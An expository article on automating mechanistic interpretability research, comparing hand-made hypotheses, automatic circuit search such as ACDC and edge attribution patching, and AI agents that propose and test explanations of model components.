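# Automating interpretability research: human hypotheses, automatic search and AI agents

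## What interpretability research consists of and which steps machines can take over

Interpretability research is the study of how a neural network turns its input into its output. Most of it now concerns large language models, which take in a text and produce a score for every possible next word or word fragment. Engineers design the layout of the calculations in between, but training sets the numbers in them, so nobody has a written account of why a model answers "Rome" rather than "Paris". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to produce such an account by breaking the model into understandable components and describing how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes this as the historical aim of the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. The team has since turned toward safety work with nearer-term benefits.

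People used to do nearly all the steps of interpretability research by hand. Search algorithms now do some of them, and AI agents do others, including proposing what a part of the network does.

### Inside a language model

A language model cuts a text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that a head working at the last word of a sentence can bring in information from a name near the start. MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") transform the vector at each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this for layer *i* as

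r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where *r* is the residual stream, *a* the attention output and *m* the MLP output. After the last layer the model converts the total into logits, one score per possible next token. The numbers that all these parts produce on a particular text are the model's activations. They change with every input, while the trained weights stay fixed.

An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, each producing a single number. The same neuron may respond to legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The obvious way to study a model, looking at which texts make a given neuron active, therefore often gives confusing results. The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern spread over many neurons, and the patterns overlap. Anthropic researchers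 report in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that superposition can arise naturally in training if the useful concepts are rare in the data. On this view, the unit to study is the feature, a direction in the model's activity that tends to be active when a recognisable concept is present.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding features. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activity as a few active entries from a large dictionary. Given an activation vector *x*, it computes

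f = g(W(x − b₁) + b₂),

where *W*, *b₁* and *b₂* are learned numbers and *g* is a simple nonlinear function, traditionally one that sets negative values to zero. Each entry of *f* gives the strength of one feature, and the SAE then rebuilds *x* from those entries. In 2023 Anthropic broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features this way. The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly, and what the SAE leaves out has no label.

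Researchers now dispute whether this second network is necessary, and the answer determines what an algorithm should rank and what an agent should label. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons extending their original function to related ones. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a single function or one that far outweighed the rest. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model using only a description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a lenient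 test, because random text rarely comes close to the neuron's subject. Using a different method, Arora and colleagues reached a compatible result in Llama 3.1 8B, where about 200 neurons were enough to account almost fully for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs.

### Ablation and activation patching

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a particular task. Researchers find circuits by interfering with the model and observing how its output changes. The crudest method is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over many texts (mean ablation).

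*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that ablation cannot separate the different facts a model uses to produce an answer. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations encode that the sentence is in English, that it concerns the Colosseum and that it states a location. Ablating a component that matters for any of these may make the answer wrong. Activation patching changes one of these facts and holds the others constant. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations, then runs it on the destination prompt, "The Colosseum is in", while replacing one component's output with the saved value. If the answer moves toward "Paris", that component carries information that differs between the two landmarks.

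The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. The measure is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". The last column shows how far each patch moves this difference from the Colosseum value toward the Louvre value.

| Run (invented numbers) | Rome | Paris | Difference | Share of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum, no patch | 14 | 9 | +5 | 0% |
| Louvre, no patch | 8 | 13 | −5 | 100% |
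| Colosseum, MLP layer 5 patched at the landmark's name | 10 | 12 | −2 | 70% |
| Colosseum, attention head A patched | 12.5 | 9.5 | +3 | 20% |
| Colosseum, attention head B patched | 14 | 9.2 | +4.8 | 2% |

For MLP layer 5 the calculation is (5 − (−2)) / (5 − (−5)) = 0.7. The researcher would keep this layer, probably keep head A and drop head B. Finding which components matter is called localisation. It doesn't show what MLP layer 5 does. The layer might look up the city, or it might only pass along the identity of the landmark for later layers to use. The shares need not add up to 100%, since head A may be relaying what MLP layer 5 wrote.

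A patch that has no effect doesn't prove that the information sits elsewhere, although that is the usual interpretation, as in *PatchLens* (2026), a presentation of these techniques for non-experts. If two components both carry the landmark and either one is enough for the answer, patching one changes nothing, because the other still holds the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads of this kind, which become active when a researcher disrupts the head that normally does the job. In one study, they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

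The direction of the patch matters for the same reason. Researchers can copy a component's activations from a prompt that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it, which tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the component is necessary. If the behaviour depends on two components together, restoring only one does not bring it back, but damaging either one breaks it. An experiment that patches in only one direction can therefore miss components that belong to the circuit.

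### The steps of a study

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine that several circuit studies done by hand had in common. One of its examples is work by Hanna, Liu and Variengien on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The list below gives the first five steps of that work, then three more that show how a researcher could then test the explanation.

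1. Choose a behaviour. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with "18" or a larger number and avoids "17" and below.
2. Write contrasting prompts. The researchers made a second set of sentences, with "01" as the starting year, that gives the model no reason to avoid particular endings.
3. Choose a metric. They took the probability of the numbers above 17 minus the probability of the rest.
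4. Localise. A researcher decides how finely to divide the model (whole layers, heads or single neurons) and patches the pieces. Here the comparison took place in late MLP layers, and earlier components, including attention heads, identified the year.
5. Propose what each component does. Early components respond to "17", and later ones raise the logits of larger years. Such a statement is a component explanation.
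6. Derive a prediction. If the explanation is right, activations saved from a sentence about 1541 should move the cut-off from 17 to 41.
7. Test the prediction by running that patch.
8. Check the explanation on new inputs, such as other centuries or prices in place of dates.

Researchers usually repeat this loop several times with altered prompts or finer divisions. Patching is useful in both step 4 and step 7. For exploration in step 4, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend changing one component at a time and keeping the prompts nearly identical. For confirmation in step 7, they recommend varying the prompts widely, corrupting everything outside the proposed circuit at once and checking whether the behaviour persists.

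The choice of metric in step 3 can change what a study finds. Probabilities depend exponentially on logits, so a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability of an answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), found that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt could change the interpretability result.

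Studies differ in how many of these steps a machine performs. The table shows the typical division of labour.

| Step | Manual analysis | Hypothesis-free search | One-shot labelling | Agentic research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a behaviour | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Write contrasting prompts | Person | Person | Person or algorithm | Person, then agent |
| Choose a metric | Person | Person | Person | Person or agent |
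| Localise | Person | Algorithm | Algorithm | Algorithm or agent |
| Propose what each component does | Person | No one | Language model, in one pass | Agent |
| Derive a prediction | Person | No one | No one | Agent |
| Test it | Person | Algorithm, for the circuit as a whole | Algorithm or no one | Agent |
| Check on new inputs | Person | Algorithm | Algorithm or no one | Agent or person |

Hypothesis-free search selects components or features by a numerical score. For example, Arora and colleagues score every neuron by its estimated influence on the verb, using 300 pairs of sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent". They keep the highest-scoring neurons and check the resulting circuit on another 40 pairs.

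In one-shot labelling, a person or a fixed script runs the experiments and a language model describes the results. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a one-shot system to compare with an agent. The system applied every available tool to ten prompts, drew the contrasting prompts at random and gave all the output to Claude Opus 4.1, which described each component from that output alone.

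Their interpretability agent, which ran on the same model, chose its own experiments. In each round it reviewed the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses about a component and requested the next tests, often with new prompts it wrote itself. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter loop. Its agent must state in advance which results would support or refute its hypothesis, and a refuted hypothesis is added to the prompt for the next attempt.

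Both of these agents start from a circuit that someone has already located because, according to Khan and colleagues, algorithms have made localisation efficient while explanation remains largely manual. Other agents carry out more of the steps on the list. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) can also start the search for SAE features that mark a given category of text, such as French or German, before it tests hypotheses about them.

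### Two ways of removing hypothesis generation

"Removing hypothesis generation" can mean that no one states a hypothesis at all. Automated circuit discovery, for example, deletes connections whose removal barely changes the output and returns what is left as a list of parts with scores. The list can omit relevant parts or include irrelevant ones, and it doesn't describe what any part does.

The phrase can also mean that the study still has a hypothesis, but a machine states it instead of a person. If an agent writes "this head copies the previous word", an experiment can refute that claim just as it could refute a researcher's.

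Arguments about automation go wrong when they treat these steps as one. An agent's poor explanations are not evidence against searching by score, and an algorithm that recovers a known circuit has not shown that machines can explain one. A search can also depend on human ideas that nobody wrote down as a hypothesis. Researchers who pair "The parents" with "The parent", for example, have already guessed that grammatical number is what matters. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that for many interesting behaviours researchers may have no hypothesis from which to build such pairs. They repeated their search without pairs, comparing each neuron's activity with zero, and their main findings held, although someone still had to choose the verbs.

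### What it means for a finding to hold up

A finding should reproduce. For automated work, this includes getting the same finding when the system is run again. Haklay and colleagues note that an agent's explanations can vary substantially from run to run, and they analysed the components of each task three times and averaged the scores. A result that appears under one reasonable metric but disappears under another has also failed to reproduce.

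It should also survive intervention. For a circuit, the standard measure is faithfulness, which Arora and colleagues define as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)).

Here *m* is the average value of the metric, "circuit" means running the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and "nothing" means ablating everything. If the full model scores 5, the circuit alone 4.1 and the fully ablated model 0.5 (invented numbers again), faithfulness is 3.6 / 4.5 = 0.8. A companion measure, completeness, measures how much of the metric remains when the researcher ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Both measures evaluate the circuit as a set of parts. To test an explanation of a single component, the researcher needs a separate intervention for which the explanation predicts a result.

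The finding must then hold on new inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold only for the kind of prompts that produced them. For example, earlier researchers had described one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head". When Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 examples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may have been fair for the original prompts, but it is doubtful as a general description of the head.

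Finally, the researcher has to test the explanation against its rivals, using an experiment for which they predict different results. In the Colosseum example, "MLP layer 5 looks up the city" and "MLP layer 5 passes on the identity of the landmark" both predict the shift toward "Paris", so repeating that patch would not distinguish them. A prompt whose answer does not depend on the city could, such as "The Colosseum was originally built as". If patching in the Louvre activation changes the model's answer from an amphitheatre to a fortress, the layer carries more than the name of a city.

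## The case for hypotheses made by people

The best argument for leaving hypotheses to people is what they have discovered this way. In a prominent example, GPT-2 Small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how the model does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They called the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence.

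GPT-2 Small preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences that the researchers generated from 15 templates. The logit of the right name was higher by 3.56 on average, and the researchers used this logit difference as their main metric. A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, drop any name that occurs twice and output the one that is left. The researchers wanted to know whether the model does something like this, and which of its 144 attention heads do each part.

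### Working backwards from the answer

The researchers started at the output and traced the information back using path patching, a variant of activation patching. Path patching replaces an attention head's output only along a chosen route, such as the direct route to the logits, and holds the other heads at their original values. The replacement values came from the same sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name repeated. If a route matters for the task, patching it lowers the logit difference.

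The researchers patched the direct path from each head to the logits, which singled out a few heads in the last layers. Three of them pushed the answer toward "Mary" and mostly attended to "Mary". The researchers guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, even one that is wrong for the sentence. To test this, they computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name movers. Two other heads lowered the logit of the name they attended to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

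A head that copies whatever it attends to would copy "John" just as readily, so something must direct its attention to "Mary". A head's attention depends on a query, computed at the position where the head is working, and on keys, computed at the earlier positions. "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably contains little about the task, so the researchers looked at the query. They patched only the routes into the name movers' queries and found four heads that mattered. Patching these heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The researchers called them S-inhibition heads because they inhibit attention to the subject.

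The S-inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "John". They might tell the name movers which name to avoid, or which position to avoid. To separate these explanations, the researchers built sentences in which only one of the two signals changed. Random new names in the same places keep the position signal and destroy the name signal. Swapping the first "Mary" and "John" reverses the position signal and keeps the name signal. When they patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from such sentences, the results fitted

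logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each signal counts as 1 if it is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and an unrelated name counts as 0. Both explanations were partly right, but position mattered more than twice as much.

The S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the first "John" without attending to it, so they must get it from other heads. The researchers patched the routes into the S-inhibition heads' values and found four such heads. Two of them attend from the second "John" to the first, and the researchers called these duplicate-token heads. The other two attend to the word just after the first "John", as induction heads do, a type already known from earlier research. After text of the form "A B … A", an induction head attends to B and makes B more likely to come next. It can do this only if an earlier head, called a previous-token head, has marked B as the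 token that follows A. The guess that these two were induction heads therefore predicted that previous-token heads existed, and the researchers found two by patching the routes into the induction heads' keys.

The induction heads in this circuit are unusual because their output marks a position. Patching in the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads from sentences with altered positions caused at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position caused less than 8% of that drop.

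Finally, the researchers ablated all three name movers to check that they had not missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated, and the researchers added the eight strongest of these to the circuit as backup name movers. They suspected that the heads compensated because the model was trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but they did not test this.

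The finished circuit has 26 heads, including a few whose attention patterns are less clear than those described above.

| Type | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Previous-token | 2 | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and so signal where the first "John" is |
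| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Write a name to the output when the name movers are gone |

### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

To test the circuit's faithfulness, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

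A faithful circuit can still leave out a lot. If a model runs two identical circuits side by side, either one alone gets a perfect score. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, in a more demanding sense than the single ablation that Arora and colleagues use. If the circuit *C* contains everything that the model *M* uses for the task, then removing the same heads *K* from both should do the same damage. With *F* as the average logit difference,

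|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every possible *K*. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The circuit did well when the researchers removed random subsets or whole types of head. They then had an algorithm look for the worst subsets, and it found some with a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit failed this test, and because those subsets mixed heads of several types, the researchers could not say what was missing.

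The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit is necessary. A backup head has no noticeable effect while the name movers are working, so for each head the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal made it matter. Once that set was removed, removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

They also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, so a researcher who checked only faithfulness would have had no reason to look for the missing heads. Removing random subsets of heads showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

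The account also has gaps that the researchers acknowledged. They studied only attention heads, although the model starts to prefer "John" when all the MLP layers after the first are ablated. They also did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

### The argument from refutability

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that interpretability relied too much on intuition, and that this had sometimes led to illusory progress. They wanted researchers to turn their intuitions into hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. The name-mover hypothesis, for example, would have been false if the heads had copied "Mary" but few other names. A high patching score by itself, however, is compatible with almost any account of what the head does.

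A hypothesis also helps researchers decide where to look next. The researchers examined the name movers' queries because those heads tend to copy anything, and they looked for previous-token heads because of the induction hypothesis. They also used automatic search to find the circuit. At each stage a program patched every head and ranked the results, and the researchers decided which route to patch next and what to test once the scores came back.

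The last part of the argument is that other people can use an explanation. Since the circuit relies on detecting repeated names, Wang and colleagues expected the model to make more mistakes when both names repeat. To test this, they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John hands something over. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23% of such cases, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. They conceded that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. Later researchers have also used the account. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies why GPT-2 Small gets some of these prompts wrong, and the existing work on the circuit was one reason for choosing the task. The circuit is now so well known that Haklay and colleagues could print a response in which GPT-5 recites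 its main types of attention head, which makes it a poor test of whether an AI agent can discover anything.

Refutability gives more protection when the researcher says precisely what would count as failure. The completeness test, for example, sets no fixed limit for "small". *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a researcher can't quietly weaken a claim such as "this head is an induction head" when the results disappoint. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, criticises Wang and colleagues for not stating the assumptions under which their patching results identify a circuit. It cites later work by Makelov and colleagues, who found that patching a single direction in a model's activity can change the output even if the behaviour doesn't normally depend on that direction. Wang and colleagues patched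 the outputs of whole heads, so this problem may not apply to their results. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) credits mechanistic work with more testable hypotheses than other interpretability research, but finds that many current interpretations still lack clear criteria for success or failure. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies formal tests to six published circuits.

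### Causal scrubbing

The work on the indirect-object circuit inspired a general method for testing explanations, which Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced in 2022. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a diagram of simple steps and states which part of the model carries out each step. The hypothesis implies that some activations are interchangeable, so causal scrubbing swaps them and measures how well the model still performs.

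Suppose a model receives three numbers and must output whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, component D combines their results, and component C is irrelevant. The test for the input (5, 6, 7) works as follows.

1. Start at the output and work back toward the input.
2. For A, pick a random input on which the first number passes or fails in the same way, such as (8, 0, 4), and use A's activation from there. The hypothesis implies that only "greater than 3" matters, so 8 should do as well as 5.
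3. Do the same for B, with an input whose second number is also greater than 3.
4. For C, use its activation on any input at all.
5. Make all the permitted swaps in the same run, repeat with many inputs and compare the average performance with that of the intact model.

The swapped activations all come from real inputs, whereas zero and mean ablation can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

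Redwood Research tried the method on induction heads in a small two-layer model. The standard account, that the head attends to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token, recovered 35% of the performance. The researchers then revised the hypothesis, for instance by allowing the head to match three consecutive tokens instead of one and by letting more information through from the first layer. The new version recovered 86%. This is the best evidence that a refuted hypothesis can lead to a better one, because the researchers saw from the low score that they should keep looking, and could rescore the hypothesis to tell whether each change helped.

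A good score doesn't guarantee a true explanation. If two properties always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing cannot show which of them a component detects. A hypothesis can also score too well by leaving out parts of the model that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers.

Buck Shlegeris, who co-authored both this work and the indirect-object study, later became much more pessimistic. In a comment on the post, Shlegeris said its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, including mediocre ones for the indirect-object circuit, and doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that was not a toy. Shlegeris also thought other researchers had little incentive to adopt the method because it made their explanations look bad, and had earlier admitted to not knowing what a score of 20% or 50% means for an explanation.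 The negative results hurt the case for manual analysis more than any single wrong label does, since the hypotheses were refutable and many of them did badly.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out the most general form of a related framework in *Causal Abstraction*. This framework also connects a model's calculations to a simpler algorithm that people can understand. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that someone has to decide which hypotheses to test with methods in this family, and that the tests may miss the structure that is there if nobody thinks of the right hypothesis.

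### Two algorithms for the same sum

Modular addition is the arithmetic of clocks, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113. The network had one layer of attention heads and one MLP layer. It quickly memorised its training examples and only much later began to get new sums right, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. By studying the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out this algorithm:

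1. Place each number on a circle by computing cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k.
2. Add the angles with the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its counterpart for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is correct.
4. Repeat this for several values of k and add the results, so that the waves reinforce each other at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

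The network used five frequencies (values of k), and a formula built from them explained 95% of the variation in its logits. Ablating any of the five made the network clearly worse, while removing everything else from the logits cut its loss (the error that training reduces) by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also measured how well the network did with only these five frequencies during training, and found that the algorithm took shape well before the sudden improvement on new sums. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still treats grokking as the most complete demonstration of this kind of measure.

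In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then asked whether similar networks learn the same algorithm, which they named the Clock. They trained one network with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to weight every position equally. If a network uses the Clock, the logit of the correct answer should not depend on how far apart the two numbers *a* and *b* are, and a small change to *a*'s vector should generally affect the output differently from the same change to *b*'s. Both predictions failed in the network with fixed attention.

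They proposed that this network uses another algorithm, the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and doubles its angle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their midpoint lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°, and doubling this gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre and has no angle. The logits of the two algorithms differ by one factor:

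Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its logits. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, so an explanation can fit fairly well even if it describes the wrong algorithm. The network with ordinary attention matched the Clock. Nanda and colleagues' result therefore held for networks like theirs, but not as a general account of how networks add.

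Later work has questioned even this conclusion. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied groups of neurons in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. Both networks arranged the pairs of numbers in nearly the same disc shape. Activity in the Clock network also depended on the distance between *a* and *b*, which was supposed to be a distinguishing feature of the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed a single description of both networks. In their description, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network picks the answer on which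 the groups agree.

The circle itself has held up better. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a robust finding across studies of modular addition, although only 34% of the accurate one-layer networks in Zhong and colleagues' study met the study's strict criterion for a circle. People have spent years revising the explanation of a tiny network trained on a task whose rules they know completely.

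### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

The modular-addition hypotheses were at least precise enough to be proved wrong. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how an intuitive label can mislead. The researchers read the ten sentences that most strongly activated each neuron they studied in the last layer of BERT, a Google language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions asked what a song means. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Looking at only one of these datasets would have suggested a clear but misleading label for the neuron.

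The researchers then checked how common this was. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and in 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets of top sentences for randomly chosen directions. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the study's four datasets. Expert labels can have the same problem, as with the "previous-token head" that did poorly when Haklay and colleagues tested it on ordinary text.

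Defenders of manual analysis can reply that hypotheses also exposed these errors. Bolukbasi and colleagues discovered the illusion by checking their first interpretation on new data, and then tested explanations for it. One was that the datasets occupy separate regions of BERT's activity, and a simple classifier could tell most of them apart. Another, which the measurements also supported, was that similar sentences lie close together, so the top sentences in any direction tend to resemble each other. They also tested whether a few unusual sentences caused the illusion, but it persisted when they removed the most unusual 10%. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues could show that the Clock was wrong for one of their networks because Nanda and colleagues had described it precisely enough to make predictions from it.

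This reply defends hypotheses, but it gives less reason for people to be the ones who write them. Further tests exposed the errors, and the annotators readily saw patterns in random directions, which is a reason not to trust a person's first guess. Further tests also take time. Wang and colleagues left out some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads because they lacked time, and Nanda and colleagues wrote that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models would seem to need automated methods.

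## The case for searching without a hypothesis

People who analyse a model by hand find only what they think to look for. Wang and colleagues, for example, left the MLP layers out of their indirect-object circuit. Advocates of automatic search prefer to have a program score every part of the model, whether or not anyone expects it to matter.

Advocates of searching without a hypothesis also point to how much there is to inspect. GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, has more than 32,000 connections between its components, and a sparse autoencoder for a larger model can have millions of features. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gave scale as a reason for automation in 2023, since inspecting neurons by hand is hard to extend to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

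An automatic search can also correct an analysis done by hand. Heimersheim and Janiak had worked out by hand which eight attention heads a small four-layer model uses to fill in variable names in a docstring, the text that documents a Python function. Conmy and colleagues ran an automatic search on the same model, and it kept five of the eight. Two of the heads it dropped turned out to be irrelevant on these prompts, and the third had only a supporting role. The search also found a head that Heimersheim and Janiak had added only later, to improve the circuit's performance, and showed for the first time where it belonged in the circuit.

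### Deleting connections one at a time

The search was ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from each component to every later component that can read its output from the residual stream.

1. A person supplies prompts that show the behaviour, contrasting prompts that don't, and a threshold τ.
2. The program runs the model on the contrasting prompts and saves the activations.
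3. It orders the components from the output back to the input and goes through the edges leading into each one.
4. It ablates one edge, so that the receiving component gets the saved value along that edge and the normal values along the others.
5. It measures how much further this moves the output from that of the full model.
6. If the increase is below τ, it deletes the edge for good. Otherwise it puts the edge back.
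7. It moves to the next edge, until it has tested them all.

The usual measure in step 5 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of next-token probabilities and is zero when they are identical. If G is the full model and H is what remains of the graph so far, the program deletes an edge when

KL(G, H without the edge) − KL(G, H) < τ.

*H* shrinks during the search, so whether the program keeps an edge depends on which edges it has already deleted. On one task, Conmy and colleagues got better results when they changed the order in which the program visited a layer's heads.

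Describing this procedure as "without a hypothesis" is slightly misleading. Conmy and colleagues point out that each deletion is a simple case of causal scrubbing, in which the hypothesis is that the deleted edge doesn't matter. ACDC tests thousands of hypotheses of this form, none of which is about what a component does.

ACDC's original results were good enough to start a line of research. On the task with the war that began in 1517, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the indirect-object task, one run took eight minutes on a single graphics processor and kept nine heads. All nine were in the 26-head circuit, and together they could do the task, but the run missed the negative name movers. With a much lower threshold, the search kept 443 edges and found the negative name movers, along with several heads that Wang and colleagues had not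 reported. Those heads may be mistakes, or people may have overlooked them. Conmy and colleagues warned that the manual circuits were themselves unreliable, but their test counted any edge outside the manual circuit as an error, even if it was a real discovery.

### How the search misses a backup

ACDC has particular trouble with components that can replace each other. In an example with invented numbers, heads A and B are two such components, and the threshold is 0.01. Removing either head alone lowers performance by 0.004, but removing both lowers it by 0.3.

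| Test | Cost before | Cost after | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 | Delete A |
| Remove B, with A already gone | 0.004 | 0.3 | 0.296 | Keep B |

The finished circuit contains only B, and its output is within 0.004 of the full model's. A researcher would probably conclude that B performs the task and A is irrelevant. If the program had tested B first, the researcher would have concluded the opposite. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC recovered only one head in a toy model where either of two was enough.

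A threshold below 0.004 would keep both heads, but in a real model it would also keep many edges that hardly matter. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used would reveal the problem, because removing B worsens the full model's result by only 0.004, but removing it from the circuit leaves neither head. But someone has to suspect that the circuit is missing something before they run that test.

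### Estimating all the effects at once

ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tests. Larger models have more edges and each run costs more, so the method quickly becomes expensive. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the effects instead. It uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed very slightly. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge that carries the value *e* on the original prompt and *e′* on the contrasting one,

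change in metric ≈ (e′ − e) × gradient of the metric at e.

If an edge carries 2 on the original prompt and 5 on the contrasting one, and the gradient is −0.1, the estimate is 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3. In practice the values are vectors, so the program multiplies the difference by the gradient entry by entry and sums the results. It can estimate every edge with two runs of the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. The program then keeps the edges with the largest estimates, positive or negative.

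EAP matched the manual circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. This was surprising because its estimates were poor. On the docstring task, they accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects of patching. Syed and colleagues found that for the worst outliers, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so EAP's straight-line estimate from the starting point overshot the true effect. They recommended using EAP to discard most of the edges and ACDC to prune the rest.

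EAP handles the two backup heads worse than ACDC does. It scores every edge on the intact model, so it could drop both.

A zero gradient causes a different error. Suppose a metric rises from 0 to 1 as an activation rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one, so patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

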